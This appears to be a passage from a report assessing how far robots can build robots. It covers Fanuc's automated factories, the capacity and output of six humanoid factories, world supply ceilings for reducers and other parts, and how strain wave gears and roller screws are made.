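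Cutting tools wear down, so a process that passes this test in the evening may fail it by morning. Machine Design describes a system at Fabco-Air, a Florida maker of pneumatic parts, in which robots pass finished parts to cameras that check their dimensions. The controller can use the measurements to correct for tool wear. If a tool breaks, the system can stop the machine or set the bad parts aside.

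Fabco-Air's machines run all night and all weekend, but only after staff have set them up and tested them during the day. Operators watch the machines on their phones and decide whether a fault is worth a trip to the factory. Fanuc has automated some of the set-up. Its *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes a plant that automatically changes the jaws holding the metal in its lathes and tops up the cutting fluid.

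An undetected fault can be expensive. The Wall Street Journal's *Working Without Workers* (2002) describes a small machine shop where a forming tool broke during an unattended run. The machine could not alert anyone, and the shop was working with a costly alloy. According to an engineering professor who visited the shop, the damage wiped out its profit for the quarter.

### From sheet metal to a cabinet

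Fanuc's sheet-metal factory makes the cabinets that hold its robot controllers. Although the cabinets are simple, Fanuc took more than 20 years to bring the factory to its present state, according to *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*.

A cabinet starts as flat sheet metal, which machines cut, bend, weld and paint, with robots at every stage. Most cabinet makers have operators working with the equipment. Fanuc's first building, opened in 2000, was the company's first attempt at full automation.

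The weakest point was moving parts between machines. Parts waited too long, and small stoppages interrupted the work. In a second building, opened in 2011, Fanuc changed the layout and added storage between steps, so one machine can pause without immediately holding up the next. It also gave the robots built-in vision, which made them much more reliable.

In a third building, opened in 2016, Fanuc added automatic checks on the angle of each bend and the position of welded studs to catch defects. In 2022 it refitted the first building with more cutting machines and a faster bending system, and that building can now produce 40 percent more than the third. Fanuc also installed devices to handle one maintenance job, cleaning the forming tools, and switched some equipment to wireless because cables kept causing trouble.

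The factory is good evidence that the sequence from sheet metal to painted cabinet can run automatically. Like the RepRap printer, it does a small part of the NASA study's Phase C. But human engineers found the bottlenecks and redesigned the equipment, and Fanuc says it still aims to run the renewed building with "minimal staff" rather than none.

### What Fanuc makes and what it buys

Fanuc makes an unusually large share of the parts for its robots. The table combines *Introduction of Factories* with the list of sites in Fanuc's *Factories*.

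| Item | Work in Fanuc's own factories |
|---|---|
| Robot arm | Machining and painting parts, assembly, testing |
| Controller | Making the sheet-metal cabinet, building the controller |
| Servo motor | Casting, pressing and machining parts, assembly, testing |
| Servo amplifier | Mounting circuit boards and fans, assembly, testing |
| Motor sensor | Manufacture at a separate plant in southern Japan |
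| Plastic parts for motors and electronics | Moulding |

Fanuc also makes some of the machines that produce these parts. Its moulding machines make the plastic parts, and a line of its compact machining centres cuts motor parts. Its main product list does not include the lathes and grinding machines that shape its motor shafts, so it probably buys those.

Neither of Fanuc's accounts of its factories includes a plant for reducers, bearings, magnets or chips, so the company presumably buys these, along with the raw metal. It probably also buys the rough pieces for its robot arms, since the only casting it describes is for motor parts. Fanuc says it buys parts from several suppliers and keeps them in stock to protect production.

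Fanuc shows that one company can automate much of the work on motors, electronics and metal parts, but we can't tell from its factories how automated the production of the parts it buys is, such as the magnets in its motors.

### The people who remain

*More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014) describes Anderson's visit to a Fanuc factory during a company open house. The factory was so automated that visitors stopped to stare at a worker, who seemed to be carrying cleaning or lubricating equipment. At the time, Fanuc used more than 2,700 robots in 20 factories. Tanzawa later said that some Fanuc factories had only a handful of people, and that most of the people in the company's factories were engineers who responded to alarms on their phones.

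The whole company is much larger. Fanuc's *Notice of Convocation of the 57th Ordinary General Meeting of Shareholders* (2026) lists 10,040 employees for the group in March 2026, including 4,842 at the parent company. Neither number is a count of factory workers, because the group total includes researchers, sales staff and repair technicians around the world, and the parent company's figure leaves out two subsidiaries that make parts and servo motors.

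Despite automation, the Fanuc group's workforce grew by 60 percent between the financial years ending in March 2016 and March 2025, from 6,327 to 10,113, while its sales in yen grew by 28 percent. Some of these employees maintain customers' machines. Fanuc has more than 280 service locations, and service brought in 16.5 percent of its sales in the year to March 2026. For Fanuc to operate without people, robots would have to take over this maintenance as well as the factory work.

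*Factory Tour to INA Facility, Nidec Sankyo* (Yamafuji and Kawamura, 2008) describes a Japanese plant that mainly made industrial robots. Of its roughly 180 employees, 50 worked in manufacturing, 80 designed the machines and their electrical systems, and 50 did support work such as purchasing, production planning and quality control. Even if robots had taken over every manufacturing job, about 130 people would have remained, and a count of factory-floor workers would have missed them. The figures are old, and AI could now do some of the design and planning.

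Machines may be able to do some of the jobs that people still do, because companies also keep people when replacing them would cost too much. An IBM manager told The Wall Street Journal that in the 1980s he and his colleagues had imagined assembling products such as computer printers without people. They found that removing the last person "cost a ton of money", and that the money was better spent on other things, such as designing products that were easier to assemble.

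## Humanoid robot factories in 2025 and 2026

Humanoid robot factories are much newer than Fanuc's. Six of them, three in China and three in the United States, belong to companies that plan to build thousands of humanoids. Some of these companies advertise robots that build robots.

Most public information about these factories comes from the companies themselves or from Chinese state media, and companies sometimes overstate what their robots do. In February 2025, for example, the head of Figure, an American humanoid maker, said its robots were performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. But a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the work in live production involved a single robot doing one limited task.

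### UBTech's factory in Liuzhou

The Chinese company UBTech started production at a humanoid robot factory in Liuzhou, southern China, on 12 September 2026. The factory covers 14,000 square metres, and UBTech designed it to make 10,000 industrial humanoids a year (Kanchwala, 2026, *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*). UBTech says the factory fully realises a model of "robots building robots".

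The company also says the line can finish a robot every ten minutes. At that pace, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts, so one shift a day on most working days would be enough. If the line ran day and night all year, it would make more than 52,000. The company's two figures are consistent, but both describe what the factory could make. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) describes the annual capacity as planned, and neither account includes a count of robots made.

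Each robot takes far longer than ten minutes to make, but the factory works on many at once. Testing alone lasts more than four hours, so if a robot arrives for testing every ten minutes, at least 24 must be under test at any time. At that rate, the automated warehouse, which holds 112 robots in 65 square metres, would fill up after about 19 hours of production.

UBTech's own Cruzr robots unload pallets and stack, load and carry goods around the factory. Final assembly relies instead on collaborative robot arms, driverless vehicles, rotating worktables and power-assist manipulators. The manipulators suggest that people still do some of the assembly, since they typically take the weight of a heavy part while a worker guides it into place. Gasgoo also reports that the Cruzr robots work with human operators. UBTech's announcement, as both outlets report it, doesn't give the number of workers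 or the share of assembly steps that the arms perform.

Planning is more automated. UBTech and the German company Siemens developed software that schedules work, distributes materials and monitors quality, and they tested the layout in simulation before using it. This software provides some of what the NASA study calls information closure, although engineers had to write it.

The published description covers handling, assembly, testing and storage. It does not mention cutting gears, winding motors or making circuit boards, so those parts presumably arrive finished.

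### PrimeBOT's 5,000 robots in two weeks

PrimeBOT, a Chinese company, sells humanoids to consumers at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000). Its daily assembly capacity rose from 10 robots to 240 in 37 days, according to Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026).

The company's production milestones imply an even faster pace. PrimeBOT announced its 5,000th robot on 25 October 2026 and its 10,000th on 8 November (Zhang, 2026, *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*). That is 5,000 robots in 14 days, or about 357 a day. At 240 a day, they would have taken about three weeks.

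Longer working hours could explain the gap. In September, Xinhua's *A robot rolls off assembly line every 2.5 minutes* (2026) showed PrimeBOT's line. At that rate, 240 robots take 10 hours and 357 take just under 15. The company could therefore have reached the higher figure by adding a second shift, without speeding up the line. Alternatively, the line may have become faster after the company measured the 240, or the company may have announced its 5,000th robot some days after making it. The reports don't include the working hours that would settle this.

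They also leave out the number of workers and which tasks machines do. The quick rise would be consistent with a line where people do much of the work, since a company can usually train assemblers faster than it can perfect robot cells. Fanuc took more than 20 years to automate its cabinet factory to its present level. But PrimeBOT may have installed automated equipment earlier and spent the 37 days getting it to run properly.

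The 10,000 figure is for robots that have left the production line. PrimeBOT began delivering robots to customers on 1 October, but Zhang gives no figure for deliveries.

### Leju's joint venture in Foshan

DF Primo Robotics is a joint venture between the robot maker Leju and a machinery company, Guangdong Dongfang Precision. Its factory in Foshan can make 10,000 humanoids a year, according to People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026). The article does not give its output or staff numbers, but it follows a robot through the factory in unusual detail:

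1. A worker identifies himself or herself at a storage cabinet, which unlocks. The system weighs and counts what is left, and can detect the removal of a single washer.
2. Driverless vehicles carry the parts to the workstations.
3. Technicians and automated equipment assemble the arms, legs, torso and head at the same time in different places. The work includes wiring and calibrating sensors.
4. Technicians give the finished robot a firm push to test its balance, and engineers test it in simulated working conditions.

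Machines therefore do much of the carrying and counting, while people take part in all the other stages. The article mentions no humanoids among the workers.

Building humanoid robots takes so much skilled work partly because the industry has no common standards for components. Li Deping, an AI researcher at Jinan University, told People's Daily Online that each robot model needs its own calibration of movement and force. That makes it very difficult to produce large numbers of robots that perform alike. Leju says the line can switch between models in a few minutes, but this means changing the production instructions, and the new model must already have its calibration settings.

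### Agility's RoboFab

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot about 175 cm tall that carries loads of up to about 16 kg. Its RoboFab factory in Salem, Oregon, covers 70,000 square feet (6,500 square metres) and can make up to 10,000 Digits a year, according to 方 (2026), in *Agility Robotics費利蒙AI中心啟用 人形機器人Digit將上市那斯達克*.

Known demand is far below that. By July 2026, Digits had worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, equivalent to about 32 robots working 2,000 hours each. Toyota's Canadian subsidiary had signed up for seven. Agility's largest known contract is for 1,000 robots over three years, about 3 percent of what RoboFab could make in that time. These figures give little reason to think the factory has run anywhere near capacity, though they don't show how many robots it has built.

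A merger and related financing have since raised about $465 million for Agility to expand, and the company then began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026 (Megaw, 2026, *Oregon Maker of Humanoid Robots Goes Public, Raising $465 Million*).

In its best-documented job, Digit had moved more than 100,000 boxes by November 2025 at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Agility's customers also include Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings. None of this indicates who assembles Digits at RoboFab.

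### Figure's BotQ

Figure has published the most about its production line. In March 2025, the company announced a factory called BotQ that would make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. In the announcement, *BotQ*, Figure also promised that humanoids would help build other humanoids before the end of that year. They would assemble some key components and carry goods between stations, so the company would not have to install conveyors.

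In April 2026, Figure reported that BotQ had delivered more than 350 of its third-generation robots, and that production had risen from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. Figure says it has "demonstrated" the hourly pace, which doesn't necessarily mean it has sustained it. At that pace, 350 robots would take about two weeks of continuous work.

One robot an hour is also too slow for BotQ's original target of 12,000 a year. At that pace, a line that never stopped would make 8,760 robots a year, and a line running one eight-hour shift on 250 days a year would make 2,000. To reach 12,000, BotQ would need to finish a robot every 44 minutes, day and night.

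Each Figure robot goes through over 80 tests and repeats exercises such as squats and jogging thousands of times to expose early failures. More than 80 percent of the robots pass their final tests at the first attempt. Figure does not report who repairs the robots that fail.

It has also not published a staff count, but it reports that its production software runs on more than 150 workstations. If each workstation had one worker and the line finished one robot an hour, a robot would take about 150 hours of human work. The true figure could be much lower if machines run many of the stations, or higher if some need several people.

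Some steps are certainly automated. One machine puts a measured amount of grease into each gearbox, and a robot picks up, scans and tests every battery cell, but neither is a humanoid. Figure automated these steps because a machine does them more accurately or faster than a person. The April update lists uses for the finished humanoids, including research, data collection, housework and developing commercial uses, but does not mention work on the production line. Figure may have put some there anyway, but it would probably have said so if it had kept such a striking promise.

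BotQ starts from less complete parts than a factory that buys whole actuators, because Figure assembles its own actuators, hands and batteries. It had made more than 9,000 actuators by April. Hundreds of outside suppliers make the individual parts, some of which need special processes such as motor winding. Figure also redesigned many parts so that suppliers could mould or stamp them. Some parts that took more than a week on a computer-controlled machine tool now take less than 20 seconds. This greatly reduces machining, but somebody still has to make the complex steel moulds.

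### Tesla's Optimus line

Tesla's plans are much larger. In October 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that "early production" of the Optimus humanoid had begun in Fremont, California. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Tesla had installed most of a line that could make 1 million robots a year, or one every 32 seconds, day and night. Musk expected the line to take a year or longer to reach this rate, and the first robots to ship to customers in 2027.

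Tesla's quarterly update describes Optimus production as an "Early Ramp" and gives no production target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). A second factory, in Texas, has a planned capacity of 10 million robots a year, but builders were still pouring its concrete floors in September, according to Zhou's *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (2026). The plans for the two factories are not yet evidence of how many robots Tesla can make, or of how much of the work robots will do.

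### Capacity, production and sales

| Factory | Stated capacity | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| UBTech, Liuzhou | 10,000 a year | No figure for the factory |
| PrimeBOT | 240 a day | 10,000 made by 8 November 2026 |
| DF Primo, Foshan | 10,000 a year | No figure |
| Agility, RoboFab | Up to 10,000 a year | No figure |
| Figure, BotQ | Up to 12,000 a year | More than 350 delivered by April 2026 |
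| Tesla, Fremont | 1 million a year, once complete | No figure |

BotQ's deliveries are not all sales, since many of the robots went to Figure's own research and data collection.

The robots also differ so much that making 10,000 of one model can be a very different job from making 10,000 of another. UBTech sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but Gasgoo reports that only 921 were full-size. The full-size robots brought in 590 million yuan, or about 640,000 yuan each, roughly 32 times the starting price of a PrimeBOT robot.

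Even the rankings depend on what counts as a humanoid. Zhang cites a market research firm that ranked AgiBot, another Chinese company, as the world's largest supplier in the same six months, with about 8,400 robots. UBTech's total is nearly twice that, so the firm must have left out many of UBTech's smaller robots.

The 921 full-size sales are the better guide to demand for the robots made in Liuzhou. At that rate, UBTech would sell fewer than 2,000 a year, less than a fifth of the new factory's capacity. However, it sold only about 45 in the same period of 2025, so it could plausibly fill the factory soon if sales keep rising.

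### How far the robots have got

No public evidence shows that robots in any of the six factories complete Phase A of the NASA scale, in which robots copy themselves from supplied parts.

The Liuzhou factory is the best-documented case of humanoids helping to make humanoids. Its Cruzr robots handle materials for building more Cruzrs. This is a small part of Phase A. Carrying a box of motors takes much less dexterity than fitting a motor into a knee or threading a cable through an arm, and UBTech does not claim that its humanoids do either of those assembly jobs.

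Humanoid makers have found similar work for their robots in other factories. AgiBot's Genie G2 arrived at a customer's plant in Nanchang in December 2025 for loading and unloading trials and later joined the plant's testing process, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026). Loading suits today's humanoids because the robot repeats a few movements and another machine does the precise work.

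Foshan and BotQ also automate parts of Phase A, but with driverless vehicles and special-purpose machines. BotQ makes its own actuators, but it has not reached Phase C because it assembles them from parts that suppliers have shaped. It is unclear how much of Phase A the robots at PrimeBOT, RoboFab and Tesla perform, because the companies have published too little about who does the assembly.

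## Parts lists and world supply

A humanoid factory that buys its gearboxes and sensors cannot build robots faster than its suppliers make those parts. In an April 2026 study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimated that the world's existing parts factories could support the production of about 500,000 humanoids a year. The supply of precision reducers sets that limit.

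### Dividing world output by a parts list

For each part, Denain and Rivière estimate how many the world makes in a year and divide by the number in one robot:

ceiling = world output of the part ÷ number of that part per robot

The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year. The humanoid in the study needs six, in load-bearing joints such as the thighs, so that is enough for 500,000 robots. The world also makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, and each robot needs four, so these are also enough for 500,000. World output of strain wave gears, which are compact reducers for tight spaces such as wrists, is about 12 million, and the ceiling of 1 million humanoids implies 12 per robot.

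A robot needs every part on its list, so the part that runs out first limits how many robots can be built. Building 500,000 humanoids would use up the world supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers but only half the supply of strain wave gears.

| Part | Humanoids a year that world output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gears | 1,000,000 |
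| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 |
| Lead screws | 2,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times the roughly 16,000 humanoids that Denain and Rivière estimate the world made in 2025. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) forecasts 90,000 sales for 2026, and the limit is less than six times that. The limit will rise as suppliers build new factories.

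Many other parts come from industries so large that robots would hardly affect them. Each year the world makes about 7 billion cameras, tens of billions of bearings, 30 million tons of wire and 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries. *Race to Infinite Labor* (Sparenblek, Dorsheimer and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery for Tesla's Optimus. A million such robots would need about 0.1 percent of the world's annual battery output.

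### What the ceilings assume

The calculation assumes that robot makers get the entire world supply of each part, although other customers already buy those parts. For example, factories make about 570,000 robot arms a year. If each arm needs six reducers, one per joint, that takes about 3.4 million reducers, a fifth of the 17 million in the study.

World supply figures also combine suppliers from every country. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* puts 40 percent of the capacity for encoders and position sensors in China, 30 percent in Japan and 15 percent in Germany. A trade dispute that cut a robot maker off from one of these countries would lower the maximum number of robots it could build.

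Even a part of the right type may not fit a humanoid. On a Tesla (2026) earnings call, Elon Musk said that Optimus had no existing supply chain, so Tesla had to build one or make the parts itself. If other designs need custom parts too, world output overstates what humanoid makers can use.

But some of the output figures are probably too low. Few manufacturers publish how many servo motors, roller screws, torque sensors or encoders they make, so Denain and Rivière treat their estimates for these parts as likely minimums. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says demand for robot components is "nearly impossible" to estimate, because robots have no standard parts list and supply data are poor.

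These numbers are uncertain, as an independent estimate shows. In *Humanoid Robotics*, Calypso Research calculates that humanoids would use about 40 percent of the world's capacity for strain wave gears, even in its optimistic near-term case. By Denain and Rivière's figures, that would be 4.8 million gears, enough for 400,000 humanoids. This is more than four times the sales Bank of America's analysts expected for 2026, so Calypso probably assumes less gear capacity, more gears per robot or far more robots.

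Cycloidal reducers have a lower ceiling than strain wave gears in Denain and Rivière's table, which describes current output. McKinsey, judging how quickly suppliers could add more, considers strain wave gears a high risk and cycloidal reducers easier to scale up. If McKinsey is right, strain wave gears could become the tighter limit as production grows.

The shortage could also come from a part that the published ceilings leave out. In Tesla's first-quarter *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Musk says that Optimus has 10,000 unique items and that production will grow only as fast as the "least lucky, lowest, dumbest part" allows. The ceilings cover only major components and give no figure for AI chips, which Musk expects to limit Optimus unless Tesla builds its own chip plant.

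### Robots with more dexterous hands

The humanoid in the study has fairly simple hands. Denain and Rivière warn that Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, and that similar designs could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. But McKinsey and Sparenblek et al. count 50 for both hands together, and TeslaMagz reports that a Tesla patent puts 25 actuators in each forearm, where they pull the fingers with cables.

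The study's basic humanoid has 22 reducers. If its hands had 50 actuators in total and each needed an additional reducer, the robot would need 72 reducers, or 3.3 times as many. With 50 actuators in each hand, it would need 122, or 5.5 times as many.

The effect on the ceiling depends on the type of reducer. If all the extra ones were strain wave gears, each robot would need 62 of them instead of 12:

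12 million ÷ 62 ≈ 194,000 robots a year

With 50 actuators in each hand, the ceiling would fall to about 107,000. In both cases, strain wave gears would become the tightest limit, instead of planetary and cycloidal reducers.

These figures still assume that existing gear factories could make the extra reducers. Finger reducers are much smaller than those in other joints, so suppliers might need new production lines. Tesla could also use another kind of gearing in the hands, and the limit would then depend on the supply of that gearing.

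Many robots may not need such hands. Denain and Rivière point out that warehouse work and light manufacturing do not require full dexterity, and that better software has let robots do precise work with simple grippers. Bank of America Institute's *Humanoid robots 101* (2025) estimates that a hand with six independent movements can perform 60 to 70 percent of the functions of a human hand. But building robots includes tasks such as inserting small parts and threading cables, which CSET says need more dexterity than picking things up and moving them. For those tasks, a robot workforce might need either better hands than the average humanoid has or special-purpose machines.

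### How other parts lists compare

Bank of America's analysts estimated that a humanoid made mostly from Chinese parts would cost about $35,000 in materials in 2025. They assumed 16 rotary actuators with strain wave gears, 14 linear actuators with planetary roller screws, simple six-movement hands, a depth camera and a laser scanner.

This robot has a different ceiling because it needs no planetary or cycloidal reducers in its main joints. Each one uses 16 strain wave gears, so 12 million gears would be enough for 750,000 robots. Those robots would also need 10.5 million roller screws, or 14 each. In Denain and Rivière's study, the ceiling for roller screws is 1.5 million humanoids, so world output would cover 10.5 million screws only if each humanoid in the study has at least seven.

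Designers can sometimes swap one part for another. Bank of America's analysts expect some companies to use planetary reducers instead of strain wave gears in the legs, or ball screws instead of roller screws. If any reducer could go in any joint, the world's 17 million reducers would supply about 770,000 of Denain and Rivière's 22-reducer humanoids, only about 50% more than their ceiling.

The Bank of America analysts expect the materials cost to fall below $17,000 by 2030, divided as follows:

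| System | Share of materials cost, 2030 |
|---|---|
| Linear actuators | 27% |
| Rotary actuators | 24% |
| Hands | 19% |
| Control system | 10% |
| Vision and other sensors | 4% |
| Energy system | 4% |
| Other | 12% |

The two kinds of body actuator make up 51 percent of Bank of America's total. That is in the middle of McKinsey's range of 40 to 60 percent and close to the 56 percent that Sparenblek and colleagues report for Optimus. The categories do not match exactly, because McKinsey usually counts the hands' motors and sensors under actuators and sensing. If the hands count as actuators, Bank of America's share rises to 70 percent.

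Actuators' share of the parts cost also depends on the robot's design. Humanoid, a robot maker, cites an estimate by the research firm Interact Analysis that joint actuators account for more than 30 percent of the parts cost in advanced humanoids and more than 50 percent in simpler ones without dexterous hands or advanced sensors. This helps to explain the 81 percent for the small Berkeley robot, which has few other expensive parts.

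### A closure estimate for one humanoid

These parts lists make it possible to estimate how much of a humanoid a robot workforce would make as it took over more of the work. The estimate below is for an imaginary 70 kg robot, about the weight Musk gives for Optimus, with Bank of America's cost shares for 2030. Most of the other numbers are assumptions, because no published parts list gives a full breakdown by mass or part count.

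Sparenblek and colleagues give two figures useful for estimating mass, the battery's capacity (2.3 kWh) and the mass of NdFeB magnets (2 to 3.5 kg). At an assumed 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the battery weighs 11.5 kg. The estimate uses 3 kg of magnets and assumes the masses of the other parts.

Body actuators and hands together make up 70 percent of the total cost. The estimate assumes that 60 percent of this share pays for motors, reducers and roller screws, 20 percent for encoders, sensors and drive electronics, 10 percent for housings, and 10 percent for magnets and bearings. Electronics also include the control system, vision and other sensors. The estimate also assumes that chips account for half the cost of all the electronics, and it splits the "other" category evenly between the frame and items such as cables and fasteners.

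The part count is entirely assumed. It treats every component on a circuit board as a separate part, so electronics dominate it.

| Group | Parts | Mass, kg | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame, housings and covers | 500 | 24.5 | 13% |
| Motors, reducers and roller screws, without magnets or bearings | 1,000 | 21.0 | 42% |
| Electronics, without chips | 5,900 | 3.43 | 14% |
| Chips | 600 | 0.07 | 14% |
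| Battery, magnets, bearings, cables and fasteners | 2,000 | 21.0 | 17% |
| Total | 10,000 | 70.0 | 100% |

Suppose that robots take over final assembly, then the machined and moulded parts, then motors and gears, and finally electronics. They buy feedstock throughout and never make the items in the last group. The closure ratio at each step is the share of a robot's parts that robots make by that point.

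| Work the robots do by this step | Closure by part count | By mass | By cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final assembly | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also frame, housings and covers | 5% | 35% | 13% |
| Also motors, reducers and roller screws | 15% | 65% | 55% |
| Also electronics, with bought chips | 74% | 69.9% | 69% |
| Also chips | 80% | 70% | 83% |

Final assembly scores zero in every column because it supplies no parts, so a company could truthfully say that robots build its robots even if its factory had a closure ratio of zero.

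The share of a robot that robots can make then depends on whether it is measured by mass, part count or cost. Machining the frame and housings supplies over a third of the mass but only 5 percent of the parts. Once the robots also make motors and gears, their share is 65 percent by mass and 15 percent by part count. Making chips adds 14 percentage points by cost but only 0.1 by mass.

The choice of parts list affects the cost column less than one might expect. With the midpoints of McKinsey's ranges and the same assumptions about what is inside an actuator, closure by cost is about 43 percent instead of 55 percent after motors and gears, and 80 percent instead of 83 percent at the last step.

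The part count depends much more on how parts are defined. Suppose the robot has 50 circuit boards. If each board counts as one part, rather than as separate resistors, capacitors and chips, the total falls from 10,000 parts to 3,550, and closure after motors and gears rises from 15 to 42 percent.

All three columns leave out the machines that make the parts, so a reducer counts as robot-made even if the robots cut it on a bought grinding machine. Bank of America's analysts say a few European and Japanese companies still dominate the supply of the high-precision grinders needed to mass-produce reducers and roller screws.

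## Gears, screws and bearings for robot joints

Reducers, roller screws and bearings are mostly steel, so a robot workforce would not need rare materials to make them. The hard part is cutting or grinding teeth and threads in hardened steel to the required accuracy of a few thousandths of a millimetre, which only specialised machines can do.

### How the four mechanisms work

A strain wave gear has a rigid outer ring with teeth on the inside. A thin, flexible steel ring with teeth on the outside sits within it. The motor turns an oval plug inside the flexible ring, which pushes its teeth into those of the rigid ring at two opposite points. As the oval turns, these two points travel around the ring. The flexible ring has slightly fewer teeth than the rigid one, so it slips back a little with each turn of the motor:

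ratio = flexible ring's teeth ÷ (rigid ring's teeth − flexible ring's teeth)

With 200 teeth on the flexible ring and 202 on the rigid one, the ratio is 200 ÷ 2, or 100 to 1. Each turn of the motor moves the flexible ring by two teeth, or 3.6 degrees, in the opposite direction. If the designer fixes the flexible ring and lets the rigid one turn instead, the ratio is 101 to 1.

Strain wave gears reach ratios of 50 or 100 to 1 in a single stage, an executive of the Japanese maker Harmonic Drive Systems says in *Producing high-precision products through a process of processing and measurements carried out*, an interview published by Japan's space agency, JAXA. They also do not need backlash, the small gap that ordinary gears leave between teeth. The drawback is that the gear's flexible ring bends constantly. At 3,000 revolutions per minute, it bends 6,000 times a minute, or 360 million times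 in 1,000 hours.

A cycloidal reducer has a disc with rounded lobes inside a ring of pins. An off-centre cam makes the disc wobble around the ring. If the disc has one lobe fewer than there are pins, each turn of the cam moves it back by one lobe:

ratio = lobes ÷ (pins − lobes)

A reducer with a 39-lobed disc in a ring of 40 pins has a reduction ratio of 39 to 1. Many lobes share the load, so the reducer withstands shocks well.

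In a planetary gearbox, the motor turns a central sun gear. Several planet gears roll between it and a fixed outer ring, and the frame that carries them turns the joint:

ratio = 1 + (ring's teeth ÷ sun's teeth)

A planetary gear with a 20-tooth sun and an 80-tooth ring gives a ratio of only 5 to 1, so designers often put two such stages in series to get 25 to 1. Bearing News' *Schaeffler Presents Innovative Planetary Gear Actuator for Humanoid Robots* describes a two-stage planetary unit that produces 60 to 250 newton-metres of torque.

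In a planetary roller screw, the threaded rollers sit between a threaded shaft and a nut. When the motor turns the shaft, the rollers roll around it and the nut moves along. The distance it moves in one turn is called the lead, and the force depends on it:

force = 2π × efficiency × torque ÷ lead

With a torque of 1 newton-metre, a lead of 2 mm and an efficiency of 80 percent, the screw pushes with about 2,500 newtons, enough to hold up 250 kg. It can carry more than a ball screw of the same size because the load is spread over many threads.

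### Making the flexible ring

The flexible ring is the most difficult part of a strain wave gear. EMAG's *Flexspline machining for harmonic reducers*, from a German builder of machine tools, gives the steps for rings 25 to 140 mm across:

1. A lathe turns a blank of high-strength alloy steel roughly to shape.
2. A furnace hardens the steel and reheats it to make it tougher. Liquid nitrogen then chills it, and a second, gentler reheating follows.
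3. A lathe finishes the hardened surfaces, and a hot oil bath relieves the stress left in the metal.
4. A honing machine smooths the inside with fine abrasive stones.
5. A hobbing machine cuts 100 to 400 teeth with a rotating carbide cutter.
6. Other machines remove the burrs and wash the ring.

The ring's wall is usually less than 1 mm thick, so even a light clamp can bend it, and teeth cut while it is bent would be out of place once the clamp was released. EMAG holds the ring from the inside with a hydraulic sleeve that expands evenly. The sleeve may wobble by no more than 3 to 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and the finished ring by no more than 5. On a ring 60 mm across, an error of 5 micrometres along the rim is about a hundredth of a degree.

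The cutter and the ring also have to turn exactly in step. With the simplest cutter, a 200-tooth ring turns once for every 200 turns of the cutter. The magnets in the machine's motors make this motion slightly uneven, and EMAG's control software corrects for it.

Some factories use power skiving, in which a gear-shaped cutter peels metal away at an angle. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026), the Chinese maker Laifual Drive says its improved skiving process has cut the processing time for core components to less than 15 minutes. It calls this several times more efficient than the usual industry processes.

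### Where skilled people remain

Skilled people have traditionally taken over after the cutting. At the time of the JAXA interview, sometime between 2012 and 2020, Harmonic Drive Systems' main plant made 40,000 gears a month, most of them by hand. Staff measured and reworked each part until it was accurate enough. For spacecraft gears, the final inspection alone took more than a day.

That account is old, but Harmonic Drive Systems' *有価証券報告書* (2026), its annual securities report, still lists machining and assembly skills among the company's greatest strengths. Machines may be able to measure and correct parts, since Fanuc's factories already measure robot parts automatically. It is less clear whether a machine can judge which small correction will fix a particular gear.

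Assembling gears, motors and sensors into complete joints has also depended on people. Yiyou, a Chinese joint maker, opened an automated line for this in Shanghai in January 2026. A company representative told Gasgoo that a manual line can hardly get below 0.1 percent defective joints, and that the new line aims for 0.01 percent. If the line meets that target, the chance of at least one bad joint in a 22-joint robot would fall from about 2.2 percent to 0.2 percent. The target covers assembly, not scrap from gear cutting.

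A strain wave gear takes roughly three hours of human work to make, judging from Laifual's staff and output. The company has about 766 employees, since its 144 researchers are 18.8 percent of the total, and it made 256,900 strain wave gears in the first half of 2026. The estimate assumes that each employee worked 1,000 hours in that time. At that rate, the 12 strain wave gears in Denain and Rivière's humanoid would take 36 hours. Factory workers alone spend less time per gear, because the 766 include researchers, sales staff and people who make other products. But the estimate also leaves out the work of making the steel and the machines.

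### Making roller screws and bearings

A roller screw needs harder steel and more grinding than the flexible ring. EMAG's *Machining of Screw Shafts for Planetary Roller Screws* describes how to make a hollow shaft, 110 to 120 mm long, for a humanoid robot. A lathe shapes the steel, a deep drill bores out the centre to save weight, and a furnace makes the shaft about as hard as a good knife blade. Hardening distorts the steel slightly, so every important surface must then be ground.

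The first grinder finishes the shaft's thin, hollow end, where the wall vibrates easily. The second finishes the thicker sections while the shaft rests on the surfaces that the first ground accurately. A third machine grinds the thread. Errors in shape and position have to stay below 10 micrometres. The grinders measure the shaft as they work, so this sequence needs little manual inspection.

The rollers and the nut need matching threads. The rollers must also be almost identical, because a slightly larger one would take more than its share of the load and wear out first. Makers can either grind them to a very tight tolerance or measure them and sort them into matching sets.

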